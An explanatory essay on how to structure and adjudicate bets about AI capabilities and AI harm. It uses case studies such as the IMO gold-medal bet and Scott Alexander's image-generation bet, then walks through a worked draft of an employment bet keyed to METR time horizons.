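A pessimist could also be paid while the danger is still growing. In *Tamay's Shortform*, Tamay Besiroglu (2022) proposed a renewable contract for people who disagree about something far in the future. After a fixed period, five years in his example, both bettors give their current odds to an intermediary, who announces them at the same time. If either bettor then chooses to end the bet, the money is divided according to how far the average of their new odds has moved from the odds they first agreed on. Otherwise the contract runs for another period. Barnett and Besiroglu were willing to use this method, with two-year contracts, for their 2022 offer to bet on AI benchmarks.

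Suppose Ana bets Ben that humans will go extinct by 2050, at an implied probability of 20%. She stakes $200 and he stakes $800. Two years later, Ana reports a probability of 45% and Ben reports 15%. One simple way to divide the $1,000 pot is to give Ana the average, 30%, which is $300. She gains $100 while she can still spend it. To discourage false reports, Besiroglu would make each bettor accept further bets at the odds they report, on whichever side the other chooses. If Ana claimed 90% while believing 45%, Ben could make her bet on extinction at much worse odds than she thinks fair. The extra bets have to be fairly large, or lying would still be profitable. But an extra bet on extinction has the same payment problem as the original one, so it would have to be prepaid or settled at the next review.

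One reader noticed that one side could have to pay the other even if neither had changed their mind. If Ana had put the probability at 60% and Ben at 10% from the start, their average would always have been 35%. Ana would still collect $150 at the first review, just because the opening odds of 20% were closer to Ben's view. Besiroglu replied that in any bet the side with the more favourable odds can expect to gain more. That is true, but in an ordinary bet Ana would have to wait for the event. Ana and Ben could avoid the problem by setting the opening odds at the average of two sealed reports, under the same rule about further bets.

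Another reader thought the whole procedure would fail, because each side often considers the other irrational and has no reason to expect agreement later. He would rather bet on shorter-term questions. The procedure also does little for someone who expects doom without warning. If nothing alarming happens beforehand, the average will probably drift down, and Ana will lose a little money at every review, with no review afterwards at which she could win it back.

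### Betting on protective policies

Simon Lermen has suggested that pessimists bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as an American moratorium on data centres, a US–China agreement on advanced AI or a federal AI safety law. A pessimist who bets that such a policy will pass wins money in a future where she expects to live long enough to use it, and otherwise loses money she thinks she would have had little time to spend.

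Suppose Ana thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing. She puts the chance of doom at 20% if it passes and 80% if it doesn't, and she cares about money only if she survives. She can buy a coupon for c dollars that pays $1 if the moratorium passes. She gains 1 − c if the moratorium passes and she survives, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. She loses c if it fails and she survives, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. The coupon is worth buying if 0.08(1 − c) is greater than 0.18c, so she should pay up to about 31 cents for a coupon she thinks has a 10% chance of paying out.

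Her opponent only needs to think that the moratorium is unlikely, and doesn't need a view about extinction. This makes the bet easy to arrange but hard to interpret. An onlooker who saw Ana pay 30 cents would conclude that she expected a moratorium. If enough people traded for her reasons, the market price would stop being a good forecast of the policy. The result also wouldn't show whether she was right about the danger, since Congress might restrict data centres because of electricity prices.

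Critics raised two more problems. First, someone who wants money to reduce the risk, rather than for herself, may have little use for it once an excellent policy has passed, and little hope of doing good with it if no policy is close to passing. Her money might do the most good if a policy narrowly failed, but in that case she would have lost it. Second, her $100 gives anyone who can block the moratorium a small incentive to do so, and she can't spend it on campaigning in the meantime.

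### What the law will enforce

In much of the United States, courts won't make the loser of a private wager pay. New York's General Obligations Law, for example, makes bets on any "unknown or contingent event" unlawful and voids contracts for them. In Britain, by contrast, the Gambling Act 2005 prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because it involves gambling, though they may refuse for other reasons.

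Calling a prepaid bet a loan subjects it to different rules. When Grilo and Colbourn discussed using a house as security, another forum user warned that a court might treat the deal as a mortgage, with limits on interest and strict formalities to protect the borrower. The 2025 donation instead used a conditional gift deed, a written promise to give money if a stated condition is met. The donor published a template but warned that it wasn't legal advice or a guarantee of enforcement. Suing over a few hundred dollars would cost more than the debt, so small bets depend on trust whether or not a court would enforce them.

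Public markets in the United States face an extra restriction on the *event contracts* they sell, which pay out if a stated event happens. The Commodity Exchange Act lets the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, prohibit contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war or other illegal acts if it finds them contrary to the public interest. This could well cover a contract on whether an AI-run cyberattack will black out a million homes, but not one on the unemployment rate.

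## Judging the outcome and handling disputes

When a court won't enforce a bet, the winner gets paid only if the loser accepts the adjudicator's decision. Good resolution criteria leave the adjudicator less to decide, but usually some judgment is still needed. For example, a 2022 bet on AI at one point depended partly on whether a round object on a llama's tail was a bell or a globe.

### Who can judge

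The cheapest option is for one of the bettors to judge the outcome, as Caplan does in his bet with Holden Karnofsky on world output. He charges nothing and knows what both of them meant by the terms. But if he rules for himself in a close case, an outsider can't tell whether he was fair, and Karnofsky has nobody to appeal to. Caplan has named three deputies, but they take over only if one of the two men dies or becomes incapacitated. His exam bet with Barnett offers more protection against an unfair ruling, because Barnett can take a disputed exam to another economist.

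A neutral person has no money at stake and will often judge the bet as a favour. The result still depends on how strict that one person is, and over several years they may lose interest or stop answering messages.

A panel reduces the effect of one odd opinion. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain disappears if all three misread the criteria in the same way. Panels are also slow to assemble, and both sides have to accept the members, as Marcus and Brundage agreed to do.

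Most prediction market companies, including the American exchange Kalshi, have their own staff settle disputes. The staff can act quickly and usually have no position in the bet. But the company often wrote the unclear question itself, so its staff may be reluctant to admit the wording was at fault.

Polymarket, a large market that runs on cryptocurrency, instead sends disputes to an outside service called UMA. People who own UMA's digital tokens vote on the answer, with votes weighted by how many tokens they own. A Wall Street Journal investigation, published by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest token holders usually cast more than half the votes.

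UMA's spokesman said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket said that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote. One voter who bets on the disputes he helps decide argued that people without money at stake spend at most five minutes on research. His stake may make him work harder, but that isn't a reason to trust his answer. UMA fines voters who end up in the minority. The fine is meant to encourage accuracy, but a voter who thinks the answer is yes and expects most tokens to go to no has a financial reason to vote no.

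| Adjudicator | Trust | Speed | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the bettors | Rests on that person's reputation | Immediate | Their own money and pride |
| Neutral person | High if both sides chose them | Fast while they can be reached | One person's strictness |
| Panel | High if both sides accept the members | Slow | How the parties chose the members |
| Platform staff | Rests on the company's reputation | Fast | Defending the company's own wording |
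| Token holders | Low among many traders | Fairly fast | Voters' own bets |

a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, an investor's view of the problem, suggests that language models could help to judge. A model would be fast and cheap, and bettors could agree on the exact instructions beforehand. It would be an awkward choice for a bet on AI harm, though, because the company that made the judge might also have made the system accused of the harm. The model they chose in 2026 might not be available in 2034 either.

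For a private bet of a few hundred dollars, a neutral judge with a named deputy is probably the best choice. A panel is worth the trouble when the stakes are larger or the criteria leave a lot to judgment.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, were looking for a concrete prediction they disagreed on. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a two-day, six-problem contest for high-school students. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

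Yudkowsky and Christiano staked no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, meaning that a reader who had trusted the two men equally would then give him twice as much weight as Christiano, since his probability was twice as high. If no AI won, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit, because his probability of that outcome, 92%, was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano later agreed that readers needn't follow this arithmetic, since neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

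The two forecasts set different timing conditions. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest it was tested on, while Yudkowsky had written about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". He chose that phrase to avoid a rule in the IMO Grand Challenge, the proposed AI contest on which they had based the bet. The rule required developers to make their AI open-source before the first day.

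Traders in Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* later argued about this difference. One thought a new OpenAI model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. Another replied that an AI built after the 2024 contest couldn't count. Christiano settled the argument by saying he would now judge only on the 2025 contest.

Christiano's ruling didn't bind Yudkowsky, and the market would resolve yes if either man acknowledged a win. So if an AI had managed it in November 2025, Yudkowsky could have claimed victory under his own wording, and traders who had relied on Christiano's wording would have lost.

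Yudkowsky didn't clarify his version, so Christiano wrote the detailed rules alone. They were on Manifold by 12 July, days before the contest, when traders gave a win a 45% chance:

- The developers had to choose their software and computers before 15 July and change nothing after seeing the problems.
- The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, the same as the students.
- It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a form that software can check.
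- It needed enough completely correct solutions for a gold medal, with no partial credit.
- A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.
- A company could mark its own AI's work if the marking looked defensible to Christiano.

If there was serious doubt about the marking, he would resolve the question to his own probability that the answers deserved gold. That is fairer than forcing a yes or no, but it gives a lot of power to someone who is also a party to the bet.

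OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Two days later, Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model had the same score on the same five problems. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the threshold for gold was 35, so losing one point would have meant silver. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs, but the contest's own coordinators marked Google's, so the bet didn't have to depend on a company marking its own work.

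The mathematician Terence Tao objected to comparisons between AI systems and students unless the companies had disclosed their methods beforehand. He pointed out that a team would do much better if its leader could give it extra days, rewrite the questions, choose the best of six answers, or quietly withdraw after a failure. Christiano's rules dealt with the first three, although he had to take the companies' word for some of it. Unreported failures didn't matter to him because one successful company was enough for the bet.

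A commenter on Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved yes and that Christiano had confirmed it. The result came in July, which satisfied both men's wording on timing. It also counted against Christiano's reasons for doubt. He had thought gold would most likely go to a traditional theorem-proving program in a year with a low threshold, but general-purpose language models won it in a year when the threshold was five full solutions.

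His separate forecast, a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, did better. In 2025 that was the sixth problem, and neither company's model solved it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. So Yudkowsky won under both the wording and the intent of the bet, but the medal was weaker evidence of a sudden advance in AI than it seemed.

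### The image-generation bet

In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 about whether AI image generators could follow complicated instructions. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available model five prompts, such as "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick", and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

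That September, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had got three right. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he made allowances for a robot that didn't look much like a farmer. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge, asked his staff to check the images. They accepted only the cat in a top hat. The llama seemed to have a globe on its tail, and the farmer's red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

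Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes most of the later attempts. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* describes another.

| Date | Image generator | Grader | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge | 2 of 5 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
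| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | LessWrong post | 4 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander | 5 of 5 |

In September 2022, using a different grader changed the score by two prompts, while sixteen months of progress changed Surge's own score by only one. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) may have underestimated how much the grader matters. They gave a 90% chance that a model would win in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", but none did. Someone who was 90% sure that a model would draw the pictures well, but only 60% sure that Chen would then agree, should have forecast 54%.

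By late 2024 Chen had stopped replying, and Alexander let the bet run to its deadline. Gwern then agreed that Alexander had won, but still had to use some judgment, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Waiting almost three years made the result much more convincing. ChatGPT produced every picture on its first try, and Alexander came to think the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some prompts right by luck. He also tried a harder prompt, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven, and ChatGPT got it wrong. Anyone who thinks real understanding means following instructions of any length could therefore accept the verdict without changing their mind.

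### One gold medal, different answers

Several markets covered the same Olympiad result, but small differences in wording made them resolve differently. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required a model that at least some members of the public could use before the contest. It resolved no on 29 July because both winning models were still experimental.

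The first sentence of the rules for Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, which had about $1 million in trades, said it would resolve yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of the year. But the next sentence required either the IMO Grand Challenge or a second AI maths prize to show that an AI had won. Relying on the Grand Challenge brought back the open-source rule that Yudkowsky had rejected. Someone who had read only the first sentence, and then the news in July, would have expected the market to resolve yes. But the last recorded trades put no at 99.9 cents on the dollar, so traders were almost certain that the named sources would override the first sentence.

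A later market, Polymarket's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28*, had wording that was too easy to satisfy. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The terms allowed a person to file the lawsuit on the agent's behalf, though the headline suggests an AI deciding to go to court. The lawsuit would count even if the court dismissed it the next day. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You* reported a price of about 45 cents for yes, and the last recorded trades were at 99.9 cents.

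A bet on AI harm needs a clause that excludes events a bettor has brought about. At 45 cents, $1,000 of yes coupons would pay about $2,200 if the bet resolved yes. A trader could have bought them and then paid a fee of a few hundred dollars at most to file a suit. The terms required a real AI agent but not one that had acted on its own initiative.

Neither Polymarket page records a formal vote, and even a vote doesn't always settle a dispute. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* reports that in 2026, traders who had lost a different market after a UMA vote sued the companies behind Polymarket for breach of contract. Manifold was more cautious with the Olympiad question and closed the version that offered cash prizes. A reply on Manifold explained that the criteria were "not really good enough" for a cash-prize market.

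### When to settle

Suppose two people bet on whether an AI system will black out a million homes before a deadline in 2029. If it happens in 2027, the person who predicted it can win immediately. The doubter has to wait until the deadline because a blackout could still happen before then.

This makes the bets settled so far a poor guide to who is usually right. Suppose people sign 100 ten-year bets on unrelated harms, each with a 20% chance of occurring, spread evenly over the ten years. After three years, about six harms will have occurred, and the pessimists will have won every settled bet. They would also have won every settled bet if the chance of each harm had been 2% or 90%. After ten years, the doubters will have won about 80 of the 100.

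A fairer count includes every bet signed, which gives a record of six harms in 100 bets after three years. Another option is to count only bets whose deadline has passed, including those that ended early, but this leaves out the long bets for years.

Bets on what AI can do have the same bias. Barnett and Besiroglu had conceded both of their bets by the end of 2023, although one bet ran until 2030. If AI had progressed slowly, they couldn't have won that bet until 2030. Karnofsky could win his bet with Caplan in any year up to 2044, but Caplan can't win before the end of that year. A list of the AI bets settled so far will therefore tend to favour people who expected fast progress, even if they are no better at forecasting. Bets on extinction have the opposite bias, because people can only look up the results if the pessimist lost.

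People can also concede or claim victory too soon. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made that January. One was that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Amid news of AI proving dozens of theorems, the author decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but the outcome turned out to be more ambiguous. A burst of news draws attention to predictions that underestimated progress, but people seldom think to check those that overestimated it when a month is quiet.

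Repeated claims give the claimant an extra advantage. Suppose Ana can claim victory every three months for three years, and each time there is a 5% chance that the adjudicator wrongly agrees. If the errors are independent, she has a 46% chance of winning by mistake (1 − 0.95¹²). Bettors can reduce this risk by allowing one claim a year and making the claimant pay for the adjudicator's time if the claim fails.

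### Late evidence and reopening

In their first bet, Ana and Ben could give the federal investigators until the end of 2031, two years after the bet's deadline, to publish their findings. Most investigations would have time to finish, but the doubter would have to wait until that date to collect if a blackout was still under investigation. The bet could end at the end of 2029 if no large blackout had occurred by then.

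For a named source to settle arguments, both sides also need to know what to do when it is late or wrong. a16z crypto describes a market that relied on a government website to determine when the 2025 US government shutdown ended. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost. In another market, about territory in Ukraine, someone allegedly edited the online map that decided the result.

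After payment, new evidence can still show that the adjudicator made a mistake. The winner can never safely spend the money if the bettors can reopen the bet at any time, but a ban on reopening it would leave even obvious errors uncorrected. The parties to the 2026 growth bet agreed to make the result final. For a bet that depends on an investigation, Ana and Ben could allow one appeal within 60 days, limited to facts the adjudicator got wrong or didn't have. After that the payment would stand, but they could still publish a correction saying who had been right. Keeping the payment separate from the public record is particularly important for a bet like Rees and Pinker's, where the cause may stay uncertain for decades.

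### When a source or a person disappears

Markets that rely on the same leaderboard of AI models have different rules about what happens if it closes. Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June* waits for the leaderboard to come back online and uses another source if it never does. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* resolves to no if the leaderboard closes permanently. The second rule is simpler, but it lets the doubter win without the forecast being tested. Barnett had noticed a similar way out of his own bet. He wrote on Manifold that he would very probably lose unless something weird happened, such as people no longer publishing results on his benchmarks.

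When a bet is about harm, the loss of a data source may be deliberate. If an agency stops publishing its AI incident reports in the year of a serious incident, a rule that missing data counts as "no" would let the doubter win because the reports stopped. As with a capability milestone, it is better to name a substitute source, and the bet should be void only if the adjudicator can't reach a view from other evidence.

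Caplan and Karnofsky's terms cancel the payment if either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is resolved, but a deputy still names a winner. That suits a 20-year bet between two people who care mostly about having a record of who was right, and it spares their families a dispute over the outcome. The same rule would be bad for a prepaid bet, because the pessimist's heirs could keep money that the optimist had already paid.

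A rule that cancels the bet when a bettor dies needs an exception if the harm itself may kill people. If Ana bets on a pandemic caused by AI and dies in it, her family would lose the winnings because the event she predicted killed her. Ana's stake should pass to her estate, and Ben's to his, so that neither family gains or loses from the order in which the two die.

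## A complete bet drafted and tested

Ana and Ben's next bet is about entry-level jobs. Ana expects companies to hire far fewer young people once AI can do a full day's work, and Ben expects them to carry on hiring much as before. They also disagree about whether that kind of AI is coming soon, so they start the clock at a milestone instead of betting on a year. Their first draft has five clauses:

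1. The clock starts when METR reports that a publicly available model completes eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability.
2. Ana wins if, within the next 36 months, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI falls by a further 20% relative to the least exposed. Otherwise Ben wins.
3. The bet is void if the clock hasn't started by 31 December 2032.
4. The employment figures come from Stanford's Canaries Dashboard.
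5. Ana stakes $400 and Ben stakes $600. Carla, a labour economist they both trust, holds the money and settles disputes.

### Which figures the bet needs

METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of many lengths, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the task lengths at which that curve crosses 50% and 80% success. Clause 1 should therefore specify an "80% time horizon", because METR doesn't directly observe whether a model passes eight-hour tasks four times out of five.

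The clause also has to specify which estimate counts. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If Ana and Ben required the whole interval to be above eight hours, the bet might not trigger until METR had harder tasks. Different methods can also produce different horizons from similar data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, which predicted the results better. Ana and Ben choose METR's central estimate anyway, so that neither can look for a more convenient method later.

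To measure the harm, they need employment figures for one age group in two sets of occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* uses records from firms that run their payroll through ADP. A research note from the lab (2026) describes it as a monthly update by age and exposure to AI. The delay is short. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), published in August, used records up to June.

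Outsiders can't check the payroll records, but anyone can download the answers to the US government's monthly household survey, which include age and occupation. The survey covers only about 60,000 households, and probably fewer than a thousand of the people in it are aged 22 to 25 and work in the most exposed jobs, so chance alone could move a month's figure by several percent. Ana and Ben keep the survey as a substitute in case the dashboard closes.

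They also need to define "a further 20%". Based on the 19% gap in the August paper, relative employment has fallen from 100 to 81. A further 20% could mean 20% of 81, leaving it at about 65, or 20 points, leaving it at 61. They choose the first. The fall from 100 to 81 took about three and a half years, and at the same average pace relative employment would fall another 16% in 36 months. Ana therefore needs the decline to speed up. With a threshold of 10%, she could have won even if it slowed down.

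### What the odds are worth

Once the trigger occurs, Ana thinks there is a 60% chance of the harm and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. The stakes imply 40%, halfway between them. If the trigger occurs, their expected gains are:

Ana: 0.6 × $600 − 0.4 × $400 = $200

Ben: 0.8 × $400 − 0.2 × $600 = $200

But Ana gives the trigger a 90% chance of occurring by the end of 2032, and Ben gives it only 30%. Before it occurs, the bet is worth 0.9 × $200 = $180 to Ana and 0.3 × $200 = $60 to Ben.

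Since a void bet returns both stakes, Ben's doubts about the trigger make the bet less worth his time but don't make the odds bad for him. If he values the time he would spend following METR's results and arguing over clauses for several years at $80, he should decline, while Ana should still be keen. The escrow could put him off even more. If they sign at the end of 2026 and Carla keeps the money in an account that pays no interest, Ben gives up about $159 in interest on his $600 by the end of 2032, assuming he could earn 4% a year elsewhere, which is more than he expects to gain from the bet. So the money has to earn interest, and each of them should keep the interest on their own stake.

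Ben could also ask for better odds. If each staked $500, for an implied probability of 50%, the bet would be worth $90 to each of them before the trigger. But Ana's expected gain once the trigger occurred would fall from $200 to $100, so she has no reason to offer those odds unless Ben would otherwise refuse the bet.

Ben's 30% needs explaining, because METR's measure was already close to the threshold in 2026. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview early that year. One more doubling would reach the eight-hour threshold, and horizons have been doubling every few months. His doubt makes more sense as a forecast about what METR will publish. METR publishes only estimates it can stand behind, and a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would probably have a 50% horizon well beyond the 16 hours that METR's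 current tasks can measure reliably. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

Ana and Ben should therefore check METR's latest results on the day they sign. If a public model has already reached eight hours, the trigger serves no purpose, and they might as well start the 36 months immediately. Each would then expect to gain the full $200.

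Ben might instead be thinking of ordinary work, where the numbers are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. A trigger based on such work would test Ben's doubt better, but the companies would be reporting on their own products, so he and Ana keep METR.

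### When the clock doesn't start

The first draft voids the bet if no trigger has occurred by the end of 2032. This is financially fair, but it gives Ben no credit for an outcome he thought was 70% likely. As with the blackout bet, they could add a separate bet on the trigger, at an implied probability of 60%. If Ana staked $600 and Ben $400, each would expect to gain $300, more than either expects to gain from the main bet. They should wait before signing it, because Ben's 70% may be partly due to the wording.

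If METR stopped publishing, for example, the first draft would make the bet void in 2032 even if every office in the country was using a model that could work for a week unaided. Ana would call that unfair, and Ben might privately agree. The same problem could arise while METR is still publishing, because it doesn't promise to test every model. At one point its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

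Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* would not work as a substitute, because it takes its numbers directly from METR and they would stop too. The replacement has to run its own tests, and it should use software tasks because METR expects horizons in different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Ana and Ben agree that if METR publishes no new time horizon for 12 months, Carla may accept one from another independent evaluator. Ben then raises his probability of the trigger to 70%, and the main bet is worth $140 to him. Most of their disagreement about the trigger had been about METR, so they drop the idea of a separate bet.

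A developer might also build a model that passes but never release it. Under the first draft, the clock doesn't start. That is mostly right here, unlike in the blackout bet, because a model that stays inside a laboratory can't replace junior accountants at thousands of other firms. But if the developer sells the model privately to 300 large employers, Ana would say the job losses could begin there, and Ben would struggle to disagree. They amend the clause to count a model once any American employer can buy it on standard terms, or once at least 100 unrelated employers use it. If METR publishes its estimate in March and the model goes on sale in September, the clock starts in September.

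### When something else moves the figures

A recession that cuts young people's employment by 15% in both groups of occupations leaves the ratio between them unchanged, but recessions rarely hit all jobs equally. If employment fell by 28% in the exposed jobs and 10% in the others, the ratio would be 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.80, and Ana would win because of a slump in office work. The 2020 recession hit restaurants and hotels hardest, so a similar one would probably help Ben.

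Neither would be happy to win or lose this way, but voiding the bet in a recession would create a worse argument, about whether AI had caused the recession. They decide to compare yearly averages instead. The baseline is the average for the 12 months up to the trigger, and the result is the average for the last 12 months of the window. This prevents one bad quarter from deciding the bet and reduces the effect of seasonal hiring. A long slump could still decide it, so Ben has to include that risk in his forecast. If he had left it out and thinks it adds five percentage points to Ana's chance of winning, his estimate of her chance rises from 20% to 25%, and his expected gain once the trigger occurs falls from $200 to $150.

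The employment figures could also fall before the trigger. Say relative employment drops from 81 to 62 in 2028 and METR reports an eight-hour model a year later. Under the first draft, the 2028 fall doesn't count, and Ana wins only if relative employment falls another 20%, to about 50. She would think this absurd, since the harm she predicted had already happened. Ben would answer that he had bet on what would follow an eight-hour model, and that employment had fallen without one.

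Unlike an early AI-run blackout, an early fall in hiring can't count as both trigger and harm, because it doesn't prove what AI can do. So they agree to void the bet if relative employment falls to 20% below its level at signing before the trigger occurs. Ana gives up a possible win but avoids having to start again from a much lower baseline. If she wants to be paid for an early fall, she needs a separate bet with a date.

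Next, suppose that ten months after the trigger, Congress passes a law requiring that a person do certain kinds of office work. Employers keep their junior staff, and Ben wins under the first draft. Ana could say he won only because of the law, and Ben could say he had always expected governments to step in. Whether the result is fair depends on whether their forecasts allowed for such a law. Ana's did. She gives the law a 20% chance, thinks it would prevent the harm entirely, and gives the harm a 75% chance without it, so her forecast is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. If they voided the bet whenever such a law passed, her chance of winning a bet that wasn't void would be 75%, and Ben would want new odds. They keep the bet as it is and add a sentence saying that new laws don't affect it.

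### When the figures change

Suppose the dashboard shows a final fall of 20.3% and Carla pays Ana, but two months later a revision changes the figure to 19.6%. The first draft doesn't specify which figure counts, so each of them would insist on the one that favoured them. They agree to use the figures shown on the dashboard six months after the window closes, which leaves time for late payroll records, and to ignore later revisions.

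The trigger can be revised too. In March 2026 METR corrected a measurement mistake, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. A correction of that size would turn 8.4 hours into 6.7. METR also replaces its tasks from time to time, and when it introduced a larger set that January, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026), so Ana and Ben can't count on it to redo an old estimate. They let a correction cancel the trigger only in the first 90 days, because moving the start of the window after two years could change who has won.

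Stanford might also change which occupations it counts as most exposed. Carla can join the old and new series by multiplying the share of relative employment that remains after each change. If relative employment fell 8% before the switch and 10% after it, the total fall is 1 − 0.92 × 0.90, or 17.2%, and Ben wins.

### The amended bet

1. **Trigger.** After signing, METR publishes an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours for a model that any US employer can buy on standard terms, or that at least 100 unrelated employers use. The clock starts when both parts are true. METR's central estimate counts, or the lowest one if it publishes several, but not an estimate that METR calls unreliable. If METR corrects the estimate to below eight hours within 90 days, the trigger hasn't occurred.
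2. **Substitute evaluator.** If METR publishes no new time horizon for 12 months, Carla may accept one from another evaluator that is independent of AI developers and tests software tasks with measured human times.
3. **Backstop date.** The bet is void if the trigger hasn't occurred by 31 December 2032.
4. **Measure.** Relative employment is the employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations divided by that of the same age group in the least exposed, on Stanford's dashboard.
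5. **Result.** Ana wins if average relative employment in months 25 to 36 after the trigger is at least 20% below its average in the 12 months up to the trigger. Otherwise Ben wins.
6. **Early harm.** The bet is void if, before the trigger, the 12-month average falls to 20% below its level at signing.
7. **Other causes.** Recessions and new laws don't affect the bet.
8. **Revisions.** The figures on the dashboard six months after the window closes are final. If Stanford changes its groups, Carla joins the two series. If the dashboard closes, she uses the government's household survey.
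9. **Money.** Ana stakes $400 and Ben $600, in an account that pays interest. Each keeps the interest on their own stake, and the winner takes the $1,000.
10. **Disputes.** Carla decides, or a deputy they name now if she can't. Either of them may appeal to the deputy once, within 60 days, over a factual mistake.

The bet will settle by the middle of 2036 at the latest. Ana and Ben should each write down both probabilities again before they sign, because the old 60% and 20% were for a bet that Ana could win on a brief fall in the first two years, and clause 5 no longer allows that.

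### What a win would show

If those probabilities still hold, an onlooker who started out trusting both forecasts equally should become 75% confident in Ana's forecast if she wins, because she thought that outcome three times as likely as Ben did. If Ben wins, the onlooker should become about 67% confident in his.

A win for Ana would show that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell much further behind after AI reached the milestone, but not that AI was the cause. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar 2026), by one of the Stanford researchers, describes the existing payroll findings as "Correlations, not causal". Carla could make the result more informative by also publishing the figures for experienced workers in the same occupations, who had no comparable gap in August 2026. If they kept their jobs while young people's employment fell further behind, a general slump in those industries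 would be a less likely explanation, but employers' reluctance to train beginners remotely would still be possible. Ana might also win partly because students had heard that AI was taking these jobs and trained for something else, so fewer young people applied.

A win for Ben would show only that the gap hadn't widened by another 20% in three years. Employers might have been slow to adopt the model, or it might have done well on METR's tasks but badly in real offices. Ben could also win if the outcome were much worse than Ana predicted. If AI cut young people's employment by 30% in both groups of occupations, the ratio wouldn't change and Ben would collect $1,000. Adding a second way for Ana to win, such as a 20% fall in the employment rate of everyone aged 22 to 25, would cover that case. But an ordinary recession could trigger this condition much more easily than the first, so Ben would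 want better odds in return.
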